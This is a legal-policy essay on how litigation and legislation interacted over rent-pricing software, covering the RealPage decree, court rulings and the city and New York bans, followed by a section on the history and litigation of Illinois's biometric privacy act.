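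When calculating a rent, the software may use the landlord's own records and public information such as advertised rents, but not other landlords' nonpublic data, with two exceptions. RealPage may keep using data from surveys it conducted before September 30, 2024, but may not conduct new surveys of nonpublic data. It may also use data from one owner's building to calculate rents for another owner's building if the second building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing owners in one area.

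The rules for training the models are looser. RealPage may train them on other landlords' nonpublic data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. The department relied on federal statistics showing that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases run longer, so the data mostly describes expired leases. The only model RealPage may train on other landlords' rents is the one that predicts renewals after an offer.

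The decree also lets the three existing models distinguish between states but not between areas within a state, and it bars any new model trained on nonpublic data from distinguishing between parts of the country at all. The department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the metropolitan areas where renters look for homes, so a statewide pattern is unlikely to help landlords coordinate locally. This reasoning seems weaker for Rhode Island, which lies entirely within one metropolitan area, though year-old data would still reveal little about current rents there.

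Other terms require RealPage to redesign features that made it harder for rents to fall. Landlords must be able to let recommendations drop below the price floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling. In the invented example above, a landlord who let recommendations go 5% over the $2,200 ceiling, to $2,310, could also let them go 5% under the $1,800 floor, to $1,710. Landlords choose the limits on daily changes, which must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage may not artificially reduce the target number of leases, which would push up the recommended rent. The guardrail for full buildings may use only the building's own data. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or hinder them from rejecting one.

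A monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the software's code. The decree lasts seven years, until about May 2033, but the department can end it after four if it decides the decree is no longer needed. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

The American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), from a group that favours strong enforcement, identified a possible gap in the decree. When a landlord types data about a competitor's building into the software, RealPage may not train models on that data or pass it to other landlords. But the decree's ban on using competitors' data to calculate rents does not cover it. A landlord who learned a competitor's vacancy rate over the phone could apparently enter it and receive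 a recommendation that takes it into account. The institute asked how this was consistent with the department's stated goals. According to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026), the government replied that the settlement fully resolved its concerns about the software. The judge approved the settlement a few weeks later. The gap may be small in practice, but a legislature copying the decree should decide whether to close it.

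### Whom the decree binds

The decree binds RealPage, its successors, its employees and people who knowingly act together with it. It does not bind Yardi or any other seller. Landlords have obligations only if they signed decrees of their own, and those can differ. As the department describes it, the Willow Bridge settlement would bar that landlord from using any outside pricing software trained on other landlords' data, while RealPage's decree permits such training if the data is old enough. Two defendants in the same lawsuit negotiated these terms, so it would be a mistake to treat either settlement as the department's settled view of what the law requires.

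The RealPage consent decree sets no precedent because the court did not rule on the legal questions. The parties consented without testimony or a trial, and the decree disclaims any ruling on "any issue of fact or law." Under the Tunney Act, which governs settlements of federal antitrust suits, the judge considers only whether the settlement falls within a reasonable range of the public interest, not whether RealPage broke the law or whether the terms are the best available.

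The decree also gives private plaintiffs no initial proof that RealPage broke the law, because it is a consent decree entered before any testimony. If the department had won at trial, renters elsewhere could have used the judgment as that proof, and RealPage would have had to rebut it.

Other companies will still pay attention to the settlement. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, an analysis for the law firm Fenwick, expect its limits on the age and location of data to guide the department's scrutiny of other pricing tools. They also warn that it is not a safe harbour, because the states may think it too weak and other plaintiffs are still suing. A company that follows the decree closely will probably not face a new federal suit, but it has no protection against suits by others.

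### Four rulings on shared pricing software

Judges in other cases have ruled on parts of the legal question, and some of their rulings appear to conflict because the judges were answering different questions at different stages of litigation.

| Case | Court | Stage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In re RealPage* (2023) | Federal trial court, Tennessee | Motion to dismiss | Did renters describe an illegal agreement, and which test applies? |
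| *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024) | Federal trial court, Washington State | Motion to dismiss | Can landlords agree by each accepting a software company's invitation? |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) | Federal appeals court, Ninth Circuit | Appeal from a dismissal | Do separate licences for the same software restrain trade if it pools no confidential data? |
| *Mach v. Yardi* (2025) | State trial court, California | Summary judgment | Did the evidence show pooled data or an agreement among landlords? |

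In the RealPage class case, the Tennessee judge let the renters' main claims go ahead but declined to treat the alleged conspiracy as illegal in itself, so the renters would have had to prove its effects on competition. They settled, so nobody knows whether they could have.

The renters in *Duffy* alleged that landlords had agreed among themselves to give Yardi their rental information, use its software and follow its recommendations. The judge found this plausible, relying on a 1939 Supreme Court decision about a cinema operator that had sent the same letter to several film distributors, naming all of them, and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could have formed a conspiracy by accepting the plan, knowing that the others had received the same invitation. Under the *Duffy* ruling, landlords could form a conspiracy in the same way by accepting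 a software company's offer, if the renters proved their allegations.

In *Gibson*, the plaintiffs said that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had bought the same price-recommendation software from Cendyn and that room prices had risen. They did not claim that the software shared confidential information between hotels. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Each hotel had bought its licence independently and could still set its own prices, and the judges reasoned that getting advice from the same source "does not reduce the incentive to compete." They added that the result would be different if the hotels had all agreed to follow the recommendations, even non-binding ones.

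*Gibson* is the only appellate decision of the four, so it binds federal trial courts across the western United States, including the court in Washington State that decided *Duffy*. The two decisions can be reconciled, however, because the landlords in *Duffy* had allegedly agreed to pool their data.

### Why Yardi won

*Mach* is the most useful ruling for comparing allegations with evidence. The renters alleged a "give to get" deal in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents and received recommendations calculated from other landlords' rents. Judge Markman let the suit go forward on much the same reasoning as in *Duffy*. The parties then agreed to first investigate whether Yardi's program used one customer's data to price another's apartments, and Yardi handed over its source code.

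Landlords entered their own rents, but the software could not use them in recommendations to anyone else. It did use information about competing buildings, and customers typically chose three to five of these themselves for each type of apartment. Yardi collected some of this information by having people call landlords and pretend to be looking for a home. The renters who sued called this subterfuge, but it hurt their case, because a landlord tricked into revealing a rent has not agreed to share it. An optional feature that predicted vacancies also used nationwide patterns, but the judge saw no sign of an agreement in that.

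The renters then argued instead that the inputs did not matter, because the landlords had accepted an invitation to use a common algorithm to beat the market. The judge rejected this too. He found only separate software licences and no agreement among the landlords ("no rim"). He held, relying partly on *Gibson*, that competitors do not break the law merely by choosing the same software.

The judge added, though not as a ground for his decision, that this new theory would probably fall under the rule of reason. The renters would then have to prove market power across all of California, which he thought would be exceptionally difficult. The legal blog Inside Class Actions described the ruling as the first in an algorithmic price-fixing case to reach summary judgment.

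*Mach* supports the case for waiting. Two judges had found similar allegations against Yardi plausible, and a legislator who read only the complaints could reasonably have concluded that Yardi pooled its customers' private data. A rule based on that belief would have misdescribed the product. But the ruling is less helpful for judging RealPage, because the Justice Department describes AIRM as feeding competitors' private data directly into its recommendations. The ruling is also only a trial court's decision under California law.

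Under California's Cartwright Act, a price-fixing agreement between a supplier and a customer is illegal regardless of its economic effects, whereas federal courts judge such agreements by those effects. The same contract between a software company and a landlord could therefore be automatically illegal in one court but require a trial over its effects in another.

### What is still undecided

Few people doubt that landlords who agree to follow a program's recommendations are fixing prices. After *Gibson*, it is also fairly clear, at least in the western federal courts, that landlords may independently buy the same software if it does not pool their private data. The litigation began over a practice between these two, in which landlords pool private data in a program that only recommends rents. No court has decided on evidence whether this practice breaks the law, or whether it is illegal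 in itself.

If a court judges the practice by its effects, the outcome may depend on how widely landlords used the software in each city. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. That market is far narrower than all of California, and North Carolina would have a much better chance of proving market power in it.

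The states' suit in North Carolina could still produce an answer. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Meanwhile, the states have been settling with landlords. Nine of them settled with the landlord LivCor for $7 million in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

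Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. But Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reported that the Tennessee judge had barred them from claiming money for their residents, because the private settlements cover those claims. By obtaining compensation sooner than the attorneys general could have, the renters' lawyers removed one of the reasons for a government to go to trial.

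The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords came closest to a trial. It was due before a jury on March 29, 2027, but a judge canceled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The District has settled with some of the landlords, including two that agreed to pay a combined $9.3 million. A jury would not explain which feature of the software was to blame, so legislators would learn more from a judge's decision on whether to order RealPage to change its product.

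## What happened to the rent-software laws?

Cities and states acted before the antitrust cases had decided whether landlords may pool private data. San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, about two years after tenants began suing RealPage and before any court had ruled on the merits of a case about rent-setting software. *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), an August summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists 14 city and county bans, the last of which starts in January 2027. New York became the first state with a ban in December 2025.

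The lawsuits still shaped these laws, because much of legislators' understanding of the software came from the complaints. In the findings of *Ordinance No. 7,974-N.S* (2025), the City of Berkeley recounts the allegations against RealPage and Yardi at length, then says it is acting "instead of waiting for court processes which may take years to resolve." Berkeley rewrote its ban after RealPage sued, and in September 2026 a federal judge blocked a central part of New York's.

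### What each law forbids

A legislature that wants to ban what RealPage allegedly did has to define it without also covering spreadsheets, chatbots and trade-association reports. San Francisco's ordinance bars landlords from using software that processes competitors' nonpublic information to advise on rents or occupancy, but allows programs that work only from advertised rents. Minneapolis makes a similar distinction. A US Senate bill sponsored by Amy Klobuchar would also target nonpublic competitor data and would add an audit process.

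New York went further. Section 340-b of its General Business Law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2025, is part of the state's antitrust statute, the Donnelly Act. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function," which has three steps:

1. The software collects past or present rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords.
2. It processes that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
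3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations has made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord never agreed to anything with a competitor. The law does not distinguish public from private data or require proof that rents rose or competition suffered, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* (2025). Violations are felonies, with fines of up to $1 million for a company and up to four years in prison for a person. Anyone injured can also sue for triple damages.

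California's AB 325, also from 2025, amended the Cartwright Act, the law under which Yardi had been sued in *Mach*. The amendment regulates "common pricing algorithms", not just those used to set rents, and covers other commercial terms as well as prices.

The wording matters most for programs that stop short of pooling current private rents. The table applies four texts to four kinds of program. The last column is the consent decree, which binds only RealPage.

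| The program uses | Berkeley, first version | Berkeley, amended | New York | RealPage decree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors' private rents from last month | Bans | Bans | Bans | Bans, with narrow exceptions |
| Competitors' private rents from four months ago | Bans | Allows | Bans | Bans, with narrow exceptions |
| Only advertised rents | Probably bans | Allows | Bans | Allows |
| Year-old private rents, for training only | Probably bans | Allows | Bans | Allows, with limits |

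### How RealPage's suit changed Berkeley's ban

Berkeley's council gave its ordinance final approval in March 2025, and it was due to take effect on April 24. RealPage sued in April, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025) reported that the judge declined to block the ordinance immediately and wanted more information about how the software worked. The city then agreed not to enforce the ban for the time being, which removed the need for a restraining order, according to Mealey's *Stay Of AI Rent Pricing Rule Eliminates Need For Restraining Order* (2025). The council later moved the start date to March 2026, and the two sides negotiated.

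The first version was badly drafted. It covered any process that used data to recommend or predict "the price of consumer goods or services" in coordination with competitors, and its definition of competitor data did not exempt public information. Yet the city stated in the ordinance's findings that it did not intend to stop landlords from using software based on public data.

In November, after talks with RealPage, the city attorney proposed a narrower text in *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms* (Brown, 2025). Competitor data would now mean only nonpublic data less than 90 days old. Companies could train models on competitors' data of any age, as long as the software did not use it as an input when calculating a recommendation. The amendments also removed a finding that the software had contributed to "double-digit" rent increases. The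 city's evidence for that finding was a 19% rise in East Bay rents over nine years, or about 2% a year. The amendments kept the sentence about not waiting for the courts.

Brown expected the changes to end the lawsuit and reduce the city's legal costs. RealPage dropped the case permanently on January 14, 2026, and Morgan Lewis says the ban began that month. Tenants therefore waited for it about nine months longer than the council had planned, and no judge ruled on whether the ordinance was constitutional.

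Limiting the ban to nonpublic data corrected a mistake by matching the definition to the city's stated aim. The 90-day limit looks more like a concession. Most leases run for a year, so a competitor's private rent from four months ago is usually still in force and is a good guide to what that competitor charges now. The federal decree stops RealPage from using such data in its recommendations, but Berkeley's ordinance would let any other seller do so. Berkeley gave up more than the Justice Department did in the decree it proposed six days after Brown's memo.

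### The injunction against New York's ban

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, on November 26, 2025, before section 340-b took effect. The judge did not rule on RealPage's request for a preliminary injunction until September 29, 2026, so the whole law was in force for more than nine months. RealPage advised its New York customers that the statute prohibited the sale and use of its software.

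RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues that a rent recommendation is advice and that the First Amendment protects advice, even when software produces it. The company relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision striking down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. It also argued that the statute went much too far. During the Assembly debate, a sponsor conceded that a small landlord who asked ChatGPT to analyse public listings "may fit the profile of price fixing" under the bill, although that landlord would not be colluding with anyone. A sponsor also conceded that nobody had been proved guilty of using software for rental collusion in New York.

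Other parts of the brief concern whether New York had a problem to solve. RealPage's expert estimated that its software made recommendations for about 2% of the state's rental units, and for no more than 21% in any one area. James's office had investigated the software in 2022 and 2023 and closed the inquiry without action. These figures come from the company, and the closed inquiry could mean either that the software was lawful or that the old law was too weak to prohibit it. But a 2% share weakens the case for an urgent ban, and it also means the ban would have cost New York landlords little.

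The state replied that section 340-b regulates anticompetitive conduct and that no protected speech is at stake. It argued that landlords who use the recommendations take part in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and that the recommendation is an integral part of it (MLex, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*, 2026). James also warned that RealPage's theory would undermine antitrust enforcement generally (May, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*, 2026).

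James has a point, since every cartel depends on communication and the organiser of a price-fixing ring cannot escape liability by calling its price lists advice. But prosecutors in an ordinary cartel case have to prove an agreement, while section 340-b treats the use of the software as the agreement. The state's argument is therefore strongest against landlords who knowingly pool private data and weakest against the landlord using ChatGPT, who has no contact with other landlords, even through a common supplier of private data.

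Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the provision that forbids landlords to set rents based on recommendations from software with a coordinating function. The lawyer Peter Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech. A restriction on commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. RealPage had asked for strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The judge rejected that test but still granted the injunction.

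RealPage narrowly won an injunction against New York's rent-software law. The judge called the decision a "close call," and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reported that the judge thought the company only "marginally" likely to prevail. An injunction at this stage rests on a prediction about who will win, so it does not decide the merits of the challenge to the statute. It also does not address whether the software breaks antitrust law.

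The order does not block a separate provision that forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing this kind of software, and that provision is apparently still in force. The order restrains the attorney general, so it may not stop tenants from suing for triple damages. James has asked the judge to reconsider and vacate the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The request appears to be still pending.

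Devlin expects the reasoning to affect other laws that restrict pricing recommendations, including some that have nothing to do with rent. An overly broad law can therefore make narrower laws easier to challenge. San Francisco's ban is much narrower, but it also restricts recommendations, so a landlord there can now cite the New York trial court's decision against it, although the decision does not bind California judges.

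### Do disclosure rules survive where bans fail?

A year earlier, another judge of the same court had upheld a different New York law on algorithmic pricing. When a merchant uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price, the law requires a notice reading "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued that the state was forcing its members to express a misleading opinion. Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the suit on October 8, 2025. The judge found the notice factual and uncontroversial, not unduly burdensome, and useful to consumers who would otherwise not know how the merchant had used their data.

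The law gives disclosure requirements some advantage over bans, but this doesn't establish that a state may require companies to disclose an algorithm but may not ban it. Courts review a requirement to state plain facts to customers more leniently than a restriction on speech, which has to pass intermediate scrutiny, as the judge in the retailers' case explained in a passage quoted in Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. The retailers have appealed, so even that ruling is not final.

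Other New York cases don't fit the pattern. A city law required food-delivery platforms to give restaurants the names, addresses, emails and phone numbers of customers who ordered from them. A judge of the same federal court treated this as compelled speech and struck the law down under intermediate scrutiny, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Torres City Law Compelling Food Delivery Platforms to Share Customer Data*. A judge there also blocked a state law that required social networks to disclose how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Volokh v. James*, 2023).

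Some bans also survive legal challenges. New York City stopped brokers hired by landlords from charging their fees to tenants. The landlords' side challenged the law partly on free-speech grounds, because it affected how brokers could publish listings. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the city. The judges found the city had shown that broker fees make housing less affordable and moving harder, and that the law helps, according to *Landlords lose appeal challenging NYC broker fee ban* (Pullano, 2026).

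A better explanation seems to be that courts look at what a law restricts or compels, and then at how well the government can connect it to a harm. A short factual notice to a customer is easy to defend. A duty to hand over customer data or explain a contested policy is harder, and a ban needs evidence that it addresses a real problem without restricting much else. New York City had that evidence for broker fees. A sponsor of the state's rent-software bill, however, had conceded that it could apply to a landlord who was not colluding.

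A notice would also be a poor substitute for the ban. It can help a shopper who can buy elsewhere, but a renter who learns that a building uses pricing software gains little if most comparable buildings nearby use it too.

### Tenants sue under the city bans

People have started suing under the city laws. In July and August 2026, tenants sued Greystar under San Francisco's ordinance and UDR, another large landlord, under San Diego's. Others sued landlords in Seattle and Philadelphia, and the city of Providence sued a landlord in its municipal court. Morgan Lewis notes that these complaints draw heavily on facts that emerged in the RealPage litigation, including landlords' public admissions about which software they used.

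The rent-software laws show one way litigation and legislation can help each other. The antitrust cases brought out facts but never reached a ruling on what those facts meant legally, and the ordinances give courts a simpler question to decide. A San Francisco tenant only needs to prove that the landlord used software that processed competitors' private data, not that landlords agreed with one another or that the software affected the market. San Francisco allows penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and each apartment may count as a separate violation each month, so a landlord who used banned software on 200 apartments for a year could owe up to $2.4 million.

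But a narrow definition gives defendants more to dispute. Many sellers have changed their products since the lawsuits began, and a landlord can argue that the version it used had already stopped relying on competitors' private data when the ordinance took effect. Tenants will need discovery on which version the landlord used at each building, and when. New York's definition largely avoids this dispute because it also covers public data.

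### Would waiting have produced a narrower definition?

The Justice Department proposed the RealPage decree 39 days after Hochul signed New York's law. If New York had waited for it, legislators could have borrowed from a detailed text. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage* highlights the decree's separate rules for calculating rents and for training models. The states' settlement with Greystar, published by the California Attorney General (2025), contains definitions of "nonpublic data" and "model training" that legislators could have reused. They would also have learned from *Mach* that a program can use information about competing buildings without any landlord agreeing to share it.

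However, New York's legislators could have written a narrower law without any of this. San Francisco had limited its ban to nonpublic data a year earlier. By October 2025, landlords settling the tenants' class actions had similarly agreed not to use RealPage software that relied on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). The Assembly had also openly discussed the ChatGPT example. New York's legislators seem to have chosen a broad law knowingly, and waiting for a court helps much less in that case than when legislators lack information.

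The state defends that choice in its reply. If the harm comes from competing landlords taking prices from a common source, it matters less whether the source used private data. James also argued that RealPage was "by no means the only technology company" landlords had turned to (Multifamily Dive, 2026). A definition copied from the decree would fit one company's product at one moment, and sellers can redesign a product around a narrow rule faster than a legislature can amend it. The state could also cite *Mach*, where the parties needed the source code to find out whose data the program used.

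RealPage also cited the proposed decree in court. To support its claim that New York could not prove an antitrust violation, the company said the decree allowed the versions of its software that the state had banned. It argued separately that the state could enforce existing law against price-fixing instead of restricting speech.

The state's reply is convincing for private data, including the older private data that section 340-b covers and Berkeley's amended ordinance mostly does not, but it is much less convincing for advertised rents. Landlords have always looked at one another's listings, and *Gibson* and *Mach* both treat the independent use of common software as lawful where landlords don't pool confidential data. A ban on using competitors' nonpublic data of any age to calculate a rent, with a minimum age for training data, would cover the conduct in the RealPage complaints without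 restricting ChatGPT. It would probably also fit the state's purpose better under intermediate scrutiny, which could matter if the judge found the case close. New York's legislature could still amend section 340-b this way while James defends the present wording in court.

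## What happened when Illinois regulated biometrics first?

When Illinois legislators wrote the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, hardly anyone had sued over fingerprint or face scanners. They had no equivalent of the antitrust complaints that cities could draw on when they banned rent-setting software. They worked from one alarming event and a general worry about data that people cannot change. The act's notice and consent rules are almost the same today, but its damages clause exposed some employers to billions of dollars in liability over missing consent forms until the legislature changed it in 2024.

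### The event behind the act

Pay By Touch let shoppers pay by scanning a finger. When Representative Kathy Ryg presented the bill on May 30, 2008, she said the company had the largest fingerprint-scanning system in Illinois, had filed for bankruptcy and had stopped its verification service that March. According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), she warned that thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were wondering what would happen to their biometric and financial data. A bankruptcy court in California had just approved the sale of the company's database.

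Ryg's introduction of the bill covered the rules on collection, storage and sale and the list of exemptions, but not the clause that would let people sue. She knew of no opposition, nobody asked a question, and the House passed the bill 113 to 0.

The legislators knew they were acting early, and conceded in the act's findings that the "full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known." They also noted that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. This argument from irreversible harm persuaded everyone who voted.

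An earlier Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* was broader. It defined a biometric identifier as any indelible physical characteristic that could identify a person, and listed fingerprints and face scans only as examples. It also would have covered public agencies from 2011, though it exempted police from the consent rules. The final bill replaced the open definition with a closed list and dropped public agencies, leaving government use to a study committee.

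### What a company has to do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information," meaning any information based on an identifier that a company uses to identify someone.

Before collecting either, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data, and destroy it once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It must protect the data with reasonable care by the standards of its industry. It may disclose the data with consent and in a few other situations, such as under a warrant. It may not sell the data or otherwise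 profit from it, even with consent, a ban clearly prompted by the sale of the Pay By Touch database.

These duties cost an honest company very little. A business that wanted a fingerprint time clock in 2008 needed a published policy and a release form, which it could require employees to sign as a condition of the job.

The penalties are much heavier. Any person "aggrieved by a violation" can sue. For "each violation," the winner may recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or actual losses if higher. The company may also have to pay the winner's legal fees, and a judge can order it to stop the violations. Legislators did not define "aggrieved" or explain how to count violations.

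### Why the suits came late

The act produced almost no litigation until 2015, when people sued Facebook and the photo service Shutterfly over face recognition. People rarely sue over small losses they may never discover, which probably explains much of the delay.

Two changes made suits worthwhile. Large online services began to recognise faces in the photographs their users uploaded, which created classes with millions of members. Employers also installed fingerprint time clocks. Employees knew about the scans and whether there was a form to sign, and the company's payroll listed the rest of the class. Five hundred workers at $1,000 each could claim $500,000 even if their employer had merely been careless.

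Defendants still had a strong argument that nobody had suffered a loss. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected it in 2019, and suits multiplied. Perkins Coie had counted more than 1,400 class actions by 2022, most of them filed after the ruling. By then judges had to settle questions that nobody had raised in the House debate.

### Can a photograph yield "face geometry"?

The act's definition of an identifier excludes photographs, and its definition of biometric information excludes anything derived from an excluded item. But face recognition usually starts with a photograph. Software finds the face, measures it and stores the result as a set of numbers, often called a template or vector, to compare with others. Facebook, Google and Shutterfly argued that the act did not cover these numbers because they were derived from photographs.

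Trial judges rejected the argument. In the Facebook case, a federal judge in California reasoned in 2016 that the exclusion referred to paper prints. In a 2017 ruling in a suit against Google, a federal judge in Chicago reasoned more persuasively that the exclusion of derived material appears only in the definition of biometric *information*. A scan of face geometry is a biometric *identifier*, and that definition applies whether the software measures a living face or a picture of one.

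The drafting history partly supports each side. The Senate's earlier version listed "facial recognition" as an example and the final act does not, which a company could cite as a sign that legislators meant to leave it out. However, the Senate version also excluded photographs, so its drafters evidently thought a law could do that and still cover facial recognition.

A newer dispute concerns software that analyses photographs on the customer's own phone. The act regulates companies that collect or possess biometric data, but does not specify whether a phone maker does either if the template never leaves the phone. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung because users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. A federal judge let a similar suit over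 Apple's Photos app advance in June, as Bilyk (2026) reported in *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, and the same appeals court then turned down Apple's appeal against class certification. According to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, Apple could owe up to $32.5 billion, which is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. The two outcomes do not necessarily conflict, since the Samsung ruling concerned what those users had alleged, but phone makers still lack a clear answer.

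### Does anyone have to be hurt?

In 2014 a Six Flags amusement park near Chicago scanned 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach's thumb for a season pass without giving his mother the notice the act requires or getting a signed release from her. Nobody stole or misused the data. The state appeals court ruled that a person with no injury beyond the violation itself was not "aggrieved."

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing harm beyond a violation of their rights under it. The court relied on the ordinary legal meaning of "aggrieved," which covers anyone whose legal rights are invaded, and on the act's purpose. If people could sue only after a thief had used their fingerprints, the remedy would come too late to help them. The court saw the threat of damages as a way to make companies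 comply before anything went wrong.

On this reading the act is an advance rule that private lawyers enforce. A Rosenbach-style suit is brought after the event, but it concerns a missing form, and a judge can decide it without knowing whether the technology hurt anyone. Such suits are therefore much easier to win than negligence suits. Legislators also learn less from them about whether biometric systems cause harm.

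The US Constitution lets federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed the suit over Google Photos on that ground. The plaintiffs turned to an Illinois state court, where Google settled for $100 million in 2022. In 2019 the federal appeals court in the Facebook case found that the plaintiffs there did have such an injury, so the same kind of claim could succeed or fail depending on the court.

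### Who is exempt?

The act does not cover information that a company captures "from a patient in a health care setting," or information it collects for treatment, payment or operations under the federal health-privacy law. This exemption is easy to apply to an X-ray but hard to apply to an online shop. A customer sued an eyewear company over a "virtual try-on" tool that showed how glasses would look on customers' faces. A trial judge dismissed the case. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived it because the judge needed more evidence on whether the exemption applied, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

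The act also exempts contractors "when working for" a state agency or local government. Union Pacific, a railway company, invoked this exemption against truck drivers who said it had scanned their fingerprints without consent. Bilyk (2026) reported in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* that the exemption did not protect the company and that potentially thousands of drivers may proceed with their suit.

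Legislators wrote the exemptions for hospitals, organ banks and government suppliers, and companies with a great deal of money at stake then argued for broad readings of them. Neither dispute shows that the legislators were careless. Any exemption in a statute with large damages is likely to attract similar arguments.

### Is every scan a violation?

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where workers scanned a finger to see their pay stubs and use the computers. The company argued that it could violate the consent rule only once per worker, at the first scan, so she had sued too late. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a claim arises with every scan or transmission.

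The majority relied on the act's text, which forbids a company to "collect" a fingerprint without consent. It reasoned that a system that scans a finger each morning collects the fingerprint each morning. The contrary view is that a person loses control of a fingerprint at the first scan, so later scans take nothing more. White Castle told the court that the majority's reading could cost it more than $17 billion. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the court acknowledged possible "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature. It also described damages as discretionary, so a judge could award less.

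In his suit against Union Pacific, Reginald Clay alleged that the company scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times to let him into its facilities (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). A worker who scans in and out 250 days a year reaches that number in three years.

| How a court counts | Negligent, $1,000 | Reckless or intentional, $5,000 |
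|---|---|---|
| Every scan, one worker | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Once per person, one worker | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Every scan, 1,000 such workers | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Once per person, 1,000 workers | $1 million | $5 million |

The last two rows use an invented workforce, but in one of the cases the appeals court heard with Clay's, the class claims ran to billions of dollars.

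Counting each scan is the wrong way to set damages because the total depends on how often people came to work, not on how many people's data the employer held or how carelessly it stored them. An employer that sold 100 fingerprints to a data broker could owe far less than one that kept 100 fingerprints secure on a time clock for five years.

### The 2024 amendment

The legislature changed the clause in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method has now "committed a single violation," and the person is entitled to at most one recovery. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

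The wording of the new maximum allows more than $5,000 per person, the figure lawyers often give. An employer that scanned a worker's finger and sent the data to a payroll company without consent could apparently owe one sum for collecting the data and another for disclosing it. Sending the data to a second recipient could add a third sum.

The sections on consent and exemptions still have their 2008 wording, although companies and some legislators have tried to change them. *An Act concerning civil law*, a bill in the 2021–22 Illinois General Assembly, proposed changes to the definitions, the consent rules and the exemptions.

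The amendment's drafters did not specify whether it applied to pending suits, and hundreds of cases depended on the answer. Most federal trial judges in Chicago who considered the question, and state judges too, held that the amendment covered only later conduct, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*.

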